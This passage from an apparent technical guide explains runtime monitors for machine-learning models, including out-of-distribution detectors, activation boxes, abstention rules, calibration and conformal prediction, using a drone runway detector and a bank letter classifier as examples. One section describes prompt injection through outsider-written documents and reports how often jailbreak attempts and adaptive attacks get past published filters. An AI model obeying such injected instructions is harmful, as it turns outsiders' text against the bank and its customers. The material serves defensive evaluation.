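where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. A picture in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0. If all 256 levels are equally common, the entropy is 8 bits, so dividing by 8 gives a value between 0 and 1. Torens and colleagues use entropy because contrast has no standard measure, and it is an imperfect substitute. A picture that is half pure black and half pure white has the strongest possible contrast but an entropy of only 1 bit, or 0.125 after scaling.

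They measure edges with a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and gives a large value where the brightness changes abruptly. Any pixel with a filtered value of at least 25 counts as an edge.

The detector then works as follows:

1. Compute the four values for every training picture.
2. Fit a beta distribution to each property. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1, with density proportional to x^(a−1) · (1−x)^(b−1). The fit chooses the a and b that best match the training values.
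3. Decide what share of each distribution counts as extreme, for example 1%, and find the values that cut it off.
4. In service, compute the same four values for each new picture and reject it if any of them lies beyond its limits.

Suppose the fitted curve for brightness puts 0.5% of pictures below 0.20 and 0.5% above 0.70. The detector then rejects a picture with a brightness of 0.74, even if the runway in it is clear.

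A practical advantage for the airline is that the supplier can keep its training pictures secret and share only the eight limits, two for each property. If the supplier won't share the limits, the airline can fit the curves to the pictures from its own tests of the detector. The monitor would then show when a picture is unlike the tested ones, which is arguably what the airline most needs to know.

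Torens and colleagues simulated a damaged camera by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but edge amount dropped sharply. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so this property alone could separate taped from untaped images. A detector that measured only the other three would probably have missed the fault.

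Dario and colleagues used the same four properties to monitor their runway detector. The monitor performed poorly on their ordinary test pictures. It rejected 19.1% of them: 4.1% that the detector got wrong and 15.0% that it got right. Rejecting 19.1% at random would have caught nearly as many errors, 3.9% of all pictures, since the detector was wrong on 20.2% overall. The error rate among accepted pictures was 19.9%, only slightly lower, because the detector does not necessarily get unfamiliar pictures wrong.

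The monitor did better on pictures that Dario and colleagues had deliberately damaged, but the results depended heavily on the type of damage. It rejected every picture with medium defocus blur, including the 58% on which the detector was still right. With medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, the detector's error rate nearly doubled, to 38.6%. The monitor still rejected only 19.4% of these pictures, about the same as without any damage, because the blur had not made the four properties much more extreme.

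### How false rejections add up

Each check wrongly rejects some good inputs, and the total grows with the number of checks. If k independent checks each reject a share p of good inputs, the share that fails at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each check rejects 1% of good inputs and the checks err independently, four checks together reject 3.9% of good inputs, twenty reject 18.2%, and a hundred reject 63.4%. To keep the total at 1% with a hundred checks, each check may reject only about one good input in ten thousand. Limits wide enough to do that would also accept many bad inputs.

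Checks are rarely independent in practice. A very dark picture tends to have low entropy and few edges, so it may fail three checks at once. Four checks that each reject 1% of good pictures would together reject 1% if they always rejected the same ones, and 4% if they never overlapped. Independence is therefore a reasonable guess for four checks, but for a hundred that measure similar things, assuming it may greatly overstate how many good pictures are rejected.

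The 1% also holds only for inputs that resemble the data used to set the limits. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff, which implies about 4% false rejections, but their monitor rejected 18.8% of the pictures the detector got right. The test pictures came from 79 runways not in the training set, and some lay outside the landing cone, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An operator should measure false rejections on its own inputs before relying on the formula.

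Torens and colleagues also use a single score that combines all four properties, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the picture's four values, μ holds their averages in the training data, and S describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. A single score needs only one limit, so each picture has one chance of being falsely rejected instead of four. The score can also reveal an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary on their own. However, an engineer can't tell from a high score alone which property caused it.

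An operator also has to consider how often the checks run. The drone's detector handles up to 15 pictures a second, so a false rejection rate of 4% would mean about 18 rejections in 30 seconds of normal flight. Torens and colleagues want to show the pilot a warning light and the number of pictures rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot could then ignore a count of 18 and respond to a count of 400. A slow rise in rejections over months calls for other methods, since it may reflect a change in the whole population of inputs.

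### Restricting what reaches a language model

A bank that uses a language model to sort complaint letters can restrict who uses the model, which data fields it receives, which documents it may draw on and which topics it handles. Ordinary software can enforce most of the first three restrictions.

The bank can restrict users by requiring a login and giving access only to staff who handle complaints, which reduces misuse and the variety of inputs. It can restrict data fields by sending the model only what the task requires, such as the text of the letter and the type of account. If the bank never sends the customer's age or balance, those fields cannot influence the category. The letter is harder to restrict because customers write all sorts of personal details into it.

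Many systems also retrieve documents and add them to the model's input. The bank can limit retrieval to an approved collection, remove expired policies, and check that the staff member is allowed to read a document before the model receives it. An approved document can still contain text written by an outsider, and that text may include instructions meant for the model, an attack called prompt injection. A complaint letter carries the same risk because an outsider writes it.

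Restricting inputs to certain topics usually requires another model. The bank could train a small classifier on complaints and other letters, use it to score each new letter, and reject those that score below a threshold. The threshold determines how many genuine complaints the bank rejects and how many irrelevant letters it accepts.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical and other weapons. Anthropic reported that 86% of a large set of artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with both. On real traffic, the two filters together increased the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. The input filter alone would presumably have stopped fewer attempts.

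*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter from Meta that looks for prompt injection. On a set of simulated office tasks, the filter reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 7.5%, so more than two in five of the attacks that would have worked without it still did. The share of legitimate tasks completed barely changed.

Both sets of figures come from the companies that built the filters. Naveed and colleagues find that vendor claims and other unreviewed sources dominate the evidence on monitoring generative AI. Their review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool for any kind of machine learning. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate the approach or tool in live use. Determined attackers also do better than standard tests suggest. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves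 Second*, adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The bank's situation is easier in one respect, since most people who send it irrelevant letters are not trying to deceive a filter. But its results will depend on how rare such letters are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 letters are not complaints, and the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the genuine complaints. It then rejects 90 irrelevant letters and 99 complaints, so more than half of the rejected letters are from customers who deserve an answer. To measure the filter's rates on its own letters, the bank has to label a sample of accepted letters as well as rejected ones, because the accepted letters include the irrelevant ones the filter missed.

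### Ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong

A valid and familiar input can still lead to a wrong answer. In the American trial of IDx-DR, the system accepted the photographs of 198 patients with significant disease as good enough to analyze. It detected the disease in 173 of these patients and missed it in 25.

Sometimes the input is sharp but lacks the necessary information. Hunfeld and colleagues found that IDx-DR gave a milder grade than a full eye examination in 4.8% of the patients it graded, but in only 0.9% when compared with ophthalmologists who had just the photographs. This suggests that some of the damage was not visible in the photographs, which no check of focus or exposure could have revealed.

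The bank has the same problem with a letter that thanks a branch for its help and mentions an unexplained fee in the last line. The letter passes every check because it is in English, of normal length and about a complaint, but the model may still file it under praise for staff.

Dario and colleagues call such failures in-distribution errors and note that engineers can rarely work out what caused them. One known cause is an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer.

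Input checks miss these errors because they do not depend on the model's output. If the supplier replaced the runway detector with software that drew rectangles at random, every check described here would still accept and reject the same pictures.

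## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong prediction

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects inputs that differ from the training data, on the theory that the model will make its errors on those inputs. On ordinary runway pictures, Dario and colleagues' detector caught barely more errors than random rejection would have. Gaps in the theory help explain this result.

### The argument for OOD detection

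The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is reliable on data like its training data.
2. A detector can recognise data unlike the training data.
3. So if the system rejects the unlike data, it keeps only reliable predictions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the argument ignores that a model may be right about many unfamiliar inputs, in which case the system discards good answers. Justifying those rejections requires the further premise that the model does badly on unfamiliar data.

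In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues trace OOD detection to these beliefs about where neural networks do well and badly. They see OOD detection as a substitute for the task that matters, which is finding wrong predictions before they cause harm. Guérin also led the work that defined the safety gain.

### Training distribution and model scope

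The difference between the two tasks is clearest in symbols. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, f(x) the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An input is out of model scope (OMS) if it falls outside D_f, the set of inputs for which the model f predicts correctly. A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, so it catches every error and never rejects a correct prediction.

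OOD detection uses a different set, D_ID, which contains all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect OOD detector accepts an input x if x is in D_ID. This definition doesn't depend on the model f, so if a supplier trains a new runway detector on the same pictures, D_f changes but D_ID does not.

The boundary of D_ID is also vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Their network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Nothing in the pictures determines the factor at which they stop being "in distribution". Researchers could call a whole set of pictures OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit, but that would not determine whether a single picture is OOD.

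Nobody can compute model scope for a deployed model without the correct answers, but it is easy to compute on a labelled test set. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge every monitor by the errors it catches.

The two sets divide the inputs into four regions. A perfect OOD detector would treat them as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepts a good answer | Accepts an error |
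| Unfamiliar input | Rejects a good answer | Rejects an error |

A model can still be right on a large share of unfamiliar inputs. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to their test pictures, the runway detector was still right on about 71% of them. Their OOD monitor rejected 95% of the foggy pictures, including nearly all of those the detector got right. An unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong prediction only when it belongs to a class the model does not know, such as a frog shown to a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog".

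Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous because the monitor does not flag them. Models can make such errors even on their training data. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures.

### A perfect OOD detector, simulated

Guérin and colleagues tested how much these regions matter with three collections of small pictures: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures, which made 27 OOD datasets:

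- Three sets contained new classes, taken from other collections.
- Three contained the original test pictures after brightening, blurring or pixelating.
- Three contained adversarial attacks.

They ran two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on all 27, which gave 54 scenarios. Since they knew which pictures were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector by rejecting exactly those. They measured its recall, the share of the model's errors that it rejected. In the terms used earlier, recall is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

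An OOD detector should do best on new classes, because the model is wrong about every input from them. But even a perfect detector had a median recall below 0.93 over the 18 scenarios with new classes. In at least half of those scenarios, more than 7% of the model's errors were on familiar pictures, so the detector missed them. Its recall was lower still for altered pictures and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

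These networks and pictures are now mainly of historical interest, and the exact figures would differ for a current model. They also depend on how many unfamiliar pictures the test contains. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of 10,000 familiar pictures, which leaves 630 errors, and wrong on every unfamiliar one. A perfect OOD detector catches only the errors on unfamiliar pictures:

| Unfamiliar pictures | Total errors | Share of errors caught |
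|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,630 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,630 | 61% |
| 100 | 730 | 14% |

A test set in which half the inputs are unfamiliar therefore makes OOD detection look better than it is. An operator that keeps its model within a well-chosen operational design domain (ODD) would expect results closer to the bottom row, where most errors are on familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, two based on the network's internal features and four on its output scores. The monitors ranked differently for detecting unfamiliar pictures than for detecting errors. One called Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar pictures. An operator who chose a monitor by its results on unfamiliar pictures could easily pick one that is worse at detecting errors.

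### Whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs

The simulation assumed that the detector makes no mistakes. Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to be that good from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) found a condition necessary for learning and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They add that some of the proofs' assumptions may not hold in practice.

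Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out more precisely which assumptions help. In their setting, the algorithm trains only on familiar inputs. In service, a share α of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution, and the detector's error rate is

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs it rejects and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. They ask whether an algorithm can bring R as close to zero as anyone likes, and whether someone can say in advance how many training examples that will take.

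| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs form a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
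| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

The top row fails because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. If no training picture shows a runway at dusk, the algorithm cannot determine whether dusk is unfamiliar or missing from the sample by chance.

If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the algorithm can avoid accepting any unfamiliar input by accepting only those within τ of a training example. It wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. However, an airline cannot confirm that such a gap exists between good and bad runway pictures, and covering the region takes far more examples as the number of measured properties grows.

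Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties. That makes the impossibility results less discouraging, but an operator still has to find out whether its own data has them.

### Detectors that measure something else

Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors reuse a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity shows whether the input comes from a different distribution, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes.

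In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. To find the best score any detector could get from a model's features, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. On a hard test, the classifier still had an error of more than 5%, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Real detectors did worse because they could not know which features to use. Choosing the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on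 others.

Uncertainty was no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, setting the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures also passed. They found the same problem with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, passed. This is a failure of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection but not necessarily a safety problem, because SNLI sets the same task with the same three labels, and BART may have answered many of the examples correctly.

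One remedy is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to put hamsters and mice there because they are closer to porcupines. Another remedy is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large outside set of pictures. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

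A detector can also do without a classifier and estimate how likely each input is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why that falls short. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, so the detector must treat them alike. But −2 is about 400 times more likely under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one, while 2 is about seven times more likely under the unfamiliar one. The detector needs the ratio

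p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x | familiar)

and the training data says nothing about the numerator. The drone's detector, which checks four properties of each picture, has the same limitation.

These results cast the most doubt on detectors of new content, such as an unknown kind of object. Severe damage to a picture can be easier to recognise, as with the defocused runway pictures. Detectors can therefore recognise only some kinds of unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues add that when only the appearance changes, as with scans from another hospital, operators may prefer a model that handles the change rather than a monitor that rejects the data.

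### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues add the ODD to the same picture. They draw it as a large region of possible inputs that contains both the training distribution and the model scope, which partly overlap.

Only the partial overlap between the training distribution and the model scope is a claim about how models behave. Dario and colleagues say the rest is convention. They put the training distribution inside the ODD because developers usually collect data to represent the ODD, but their own data met this condition only after they deleted the pictures outside the landing cone. They put the model scope inside the ODD because nobody should use the model elsewhere, although it may well give correct answers there. An operator can't assume that a bought model's training distribution or scope lies inside the ODD.

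The diagram leads to three kinds of monitor:

- **ODD monitors** reject violations of the written operating conditions, usually by applying rules to sensor data.
- **OOD monitors** reject inputs that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. Under this definition, they may use only the input and other data about the situation.
- **OMS monitors** look for signs that the model has failed, using its internal activity or its outputs.

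Most researchers would call a monitor of internal features an OOD detector, but Dario and colleagues count it as an OMS monitor. An unusual internal pattern may come from an unusual picture or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

The classification works well for deciding where to install a monitor, since ODD and OOD monitors can run before the model does. It works less well for a monitor that reads only the input but has learned from the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues avoid this by treating OOD and OMS as two ways to evaluate a monitor, whatever data it reads.

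### Boxes around internal activations

Outside-the-Box, the monitor with the highest recall for errors, uses a simple idea: when the network is right, its internal activity usually stays within certain limits. Engineers build such a monitor as follows:

1. Run the network on its training pictures and record the values in one of its last layers. Each picture, or each detected object, gives a list of numbers.
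2. Discard the lists from cases the network got wrong.
3. Sort the remaining lists by class and, if they form separate clusters, by cluster.
4. For each group, record the lowest and highest value at each position in the list. These limits form a box.
5. In service, compare each new list with the boxes for the predicted class. Accept the prediction if the list fits inside one of them.

Suppose the layer has only two values, and three correct detections gave (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6). The box runs from 2 to 4 for the first value and from 5 to 7 for the second, so the monitor accepts (3, 6) and rejects (8, 2). If the engineers had kept a wrong detection at (9, 1), the box would run from 2 to 9 and from 1 to 7. Its area would grow from 4 to 42, and the monitor would accept (8, 2).

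In tests by Guérin and colleagues, discarding the wrong cases raised average recall over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision, the share of rejections that were actual errors, stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but discarding these cases adds no overhead in service.

Dario and colleagues fitted boxes to the runway detector. The box monitor rejected 10.6% of the ordinary test pictures, made up of 4.0% that the detector got wrong and 6.6% that it got right. Rejecting as many pictures at random would have caught errors in about 2.1% of the test pictures. The four-property OOD monitor caught nearly as many errors as the box monitor, but it also rejected more than twice as many pictures that the detector got right.

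The box monitor did badly on damaged pictures. With medium electronic noise, the detector was wrong on 60% of pictures. The box monitor rejected only about 6% of those errors but 37% of the correct answers, so the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 60% to 69%. A likely reason is that this monitor checks the activations behind each rectangle the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway and draw no rectangle. The OOD monitor rejected all the errors at this noise level. Dario and colleagues therefore run it first and apply the box monitor only to pictures that pass.

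### A monitor trained on degraded data

Vardal and colleagues train a separate network to predict how well the model will perform under given conditions. Their example is a classifier of German speed-limit signs that is right on 98% of clean pictures. They degraded 4,110 test pictures with haze and blur, which stand for fog, spray or grease on the lens. The formula for haze is

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C

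where x is a pixel, C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength. At ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only haze remains.

Vardal and colleagues combined five levels of haze with five of blur to make 25 versions of the dataset. They ran the sign classifier on each version and labelled the whole version by its accuracy. They labelled the 15 versions with at least 70% accuracy as normal operation. For the seven between 40% and 70%, the car would limit its speed, and for the three below 40%, it would stop or hand over to a person. They then trained the monitor to predict the label from a single picture. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing "normal".

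The 92% is probably optimistic. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded pictures before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both. They also used only uniform, artificial haze and blur, and plan to test more realistic conditions.

A more basic limit is that the labels describe conditions, not individual errors. If the sign classifier is right on 75% of a version's pictures, the monitor learns to label all of them normal, including the 25% that the classifier gets wrong. Such a monitor can signal a car to slow down in fog, but it cannot identify which signs the classifier has misread.

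### Predicting missed people

An object detector may miss a person and return nothing, leaving no wrong output to check. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for this case in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They labelled a picture unsafe if YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed at least one person in it, and trained a network to predict that label.

Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same picture from DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from unlabelled pictures. The trained network converts each into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

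s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the detector found everyone, and in different directions when it missed someone. The monitor rejects the picture if s, which measures how closely the directions match, is too low. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never point the same way, so the monitor should reject an input that neither model can interpret.

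Zimmermann and colleagues allowed the monitor to reject 5% of the safe pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people when the system accepted every picture, and 84.5% of those in the pictures that the monitor accepted. With three OOD methods, adapted to the same task and set to the same false-alarm rate, the figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%. The pictures came from the same source as the training data, so there was nothing unfamiliar for these methods to detect. This is the clearest evidence here that a monitor can find errors on familiar inputs if it learns from errors.

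The monitor's advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar pictures. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in pictures the monitor accepted, compared with 29.1% without the monitor and 32.8% with the best OOD method. On sketches, OOD methods did better than the trained monitor. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, which contradicts its results table.

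### Checking for features that matter to the task

One can also check that a network's internal activity contains the information needed for a sound prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* does this for a network that locates the corners of a runway. The researchers split its activity into 512 recurring patterns. They called a pattern "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in pictures from four sources (two flight or satellite simulators and two satellite services) and "stylistic" if it depended on the source. Contentful patterns tended to respond to features such as threshold markings and runway edges, and they carried about 82% of the weight in the network's final stage.

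The monitor rejects a picture by default, and each pattern it looks for can only move it towards acceptance. With 34 patterns, it scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect. That score measures how well the monitor separated pictures that contained a runway from crops that did not, not how well it finds wrong corner positions. The researchers use "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that fail to activate the patterns the network relies on. Guérin and colleagues apply the term to any picture for which the prediction is wrong, even if every expected pattern is present.

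### What an operator with only an interface can use

An airline that can only send images to the runway detector and receive bounding boxes can use some of these methods but not others, depending on what the monitor reads during operation.

| Monitor | Reads in service | Open to the airline? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | Picture | Yes |
| Monitor trained on degraded data | Picture | Yes |
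| Boxes around activations | Internal activity | No |
| Comparison of YOLOv8 with DINO | Picture and internal activity | No |
| Check for task-relevant features | Internal activity | No |

OOD detectors that measure distances between a classifier's features are closed to the airline as well.

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a simpler monitor on DINO's description of the picture alone, using the same labels for missed people. Building it requires running the detector on labelled pictures, but not access to the detector's internals. YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people in the pictures this monitor accepted, compared with 84.5% with the full monitor and 64.3% with no monitor. A third version, which kept the detector's internal features but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, reached 83.7%. Most of the full monitor's advantage over the simpler one therefore seems to come from access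 to the detector's internal features, at least for this task.

The airline could still build the simpler version. It would run the runway detector on a few thousand labelled approach pictures, mark each result right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict that mark from a general-purpose model's description of the picture. Unlike a monitor trained on whole degraded datasets, this one would learn from individual errors. With an error rate near 20%, 5,000 pictures would supply about 1,000 errors. If the detector were wrong on one picture in 10,000, the same 5,000 pictures would probably contain no errors, and the airline would have to degrade them deliberately or use OOD detection instead.

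## Letting the model abstain when it is uncertain

Many models return a confidence score with each answer. If answers with low scores tend to be wrong more often, the system can abstain, or withhold its answer, when the estimated chance of error is too high. The operator has to decide whether the score predicts errors well enough to use and how high a chance of error to accept.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters in the 1950s, gave his name to the standard rule for when to abstain. It compares two costs. Let e be the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of an error and R the cost of a rejection:

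expected cost of accepting = e · L

cost of rejecting = R

Rejecting is cheaper when e · L > R, so the system should abstain when e > R ÷ L.

Suppose a misfiled complaint letter costs the bank £20 in delay and rework, and having a staff member read and file a letter costs £2. The model should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%, the ratio of £2 to £20. Accepting an answer with a 4% chance of error costs 80p on average, which is less than £2. With a 30% chance of error, the average cost is £6, so the letter should go to a person.

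*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that if an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the model should abstain when the most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − c. The cost c may differ from case to case, for example if some letters take staff longer to read. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstain. The decision depends only on which of these ranges the probability falls in, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes.

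The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that in eye screening a missed disease carries a penalty of 100, an unnecessary referral 5, and a specialist's reading of the photographs 1. If p is the probability of disease, answering "no disease" has an expected penalty of 100p, which is below 1 only if p is under 1%. Answering "disease" has an expected penalty of 5(1 − p), which is below 1 only if p is over 80%. The specialist should therefore read the photographs when p is between 1% and 80%.

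*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. An operator has a score that may not resemble a probability, and has to test whether it does.

### Risk-coverage curves

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 letters with known categories, and the model misfiles 200. The bank then sets a confidence threshold, accepts only answers at or above it, and records how the results change as it raises the threshold.

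| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted error rate | Lowest possible error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 20.0% | 20.0% | £4,000 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 130 | 14.4% | 11.1% | £2,800 |
| 0.70 | 78% | 80 | 10.3% | 0% | £2,040 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 25 | 5.0% | 0% | £1,500 |
| 0.97 | 20% | 4 | 2.0% | 0% | £1,680 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted inputs against coverage. The error rate falls as coverage shrinks if the score is informative, but stays flat if the score is unrelated to errors, as it would with random rejection.

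The fifth column shows the lowest possible error rate, which a score would achieve if it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the coverage, this rate is 0 when c is at most a, and 1 − a ÷ c above that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real models fall short of this ideal and trace the shortfall to ambiguous cases, models that are too simple for the task, and scores that rank cases badly. An operator who cannot change the model can still look for a score that ranks cases better.

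The last column gives the cost at £20 for each accepted error and £2 for each rejected letter. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.90 costs the least, and it is also the threshold Chow's rule gives for these costs. At 0.97 the bank pays staff to read hundreds of letters that the model would have filed correctly.

The bottom row is also based on only 4 errors among 200 letters, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. A bank that wants to promise an error rate of 2% needs many more labelled letters than one that only wants to know whether the error rate falls as the model abstains more.

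### Calibration and overconfidence

Chow's rule picked the right row because the scores in this example mean what they appear to mean. A score is calibrated if, among the cases with a score of 0.9, about 90% of the answers are correct, and likewise for every other value. A common measure of the discrepancy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an engineer groups the cases into bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

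ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, and n is the total. If 100 of the 1,000 letters fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, but the model files only 85 of them correctly, that bin adds 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 to the ECE.

An overconfident model reports scores that are too high. Suppose the bank's model gives a score of at least 0.9 to every letter whose score should be 0.7 or more, but keeps the letters in the same order. The risk-coverage curve does not change, because it depends only on the order. However, a threshold of 0.90 now accepts 780 letters instead of 500, with 80 errors instead of 25, and the total cost rises from £1,500 to £2,040. The bank can correct this without changing the model by labelling some letters and moving the threshold.

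Overconfidence does more damage when it changes how cases rank by confidence, so that wrong answers score as high as right ones. Rescaling the scores does little to fix this. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It made image classifiers much better calibrated but left the gap to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it reordered the cases. The operator of a bought model can use temperature scaling only if the provider exposes the raw scores, and averaging only if the provider supplies several models.

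A good curve can also deteriorate in new conditions. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test pictures more and more severely, the curve dropped further below the ideal, and they found a similar problem with cancer images from a different hospital system. Low scores no longer picked out the errors. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose combining the uncertainty of a car's object detector with measurements of the weather and light, so that confidence drops in fog even if the detector's own score does not. This requires working out beforehand how much fog matters.

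### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, which is larger when the model is less certain. It also comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer. For the bank, the procedure would be:

1. Set aside n labelled letters that nobody used to train the model. Suppose n = 99.
2. For each letter, compute 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct category. A high value means that the correct category looked unlikely to the model.
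3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Suppose α = 10%.
4. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is position 90. Call its value q, and suppose q = 0.85.
5. For each new letter, put every category with a confidence of at least 1 − q = 0.15 in the set.

If the model gives a new letter 0.70 for "fees", 0.20 for "transfers" and less than 0.15 for everything else, the set is {fees, transfers}. A letter with 0.95 for "fees" gets the set {fees}.

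The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

and the reason is short. If the new letter comes from the same source as the 99 others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the correct category is in the set. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good or its confidence to be calibrated. A poor model simply produces larger sets, and in the extreme case every set lists all twelve categories.

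The method is attractive for black-box models because it needs only a score for each possible answer. The bank could use it as a monitor by accepting letters whose set contains one category and sending the rest to staff. But the guarantee covers all letters together and may not hold for the accepted ones alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 letters get a single category. The guarantee allows about 100 misses, and if all of them fall among those 600 letters, the error rate for accepted letters is 16.7%, so the bank still has to measure that rate.

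In work on conformal prediction, "coverage" usually means the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, not the share of cases the system answers.

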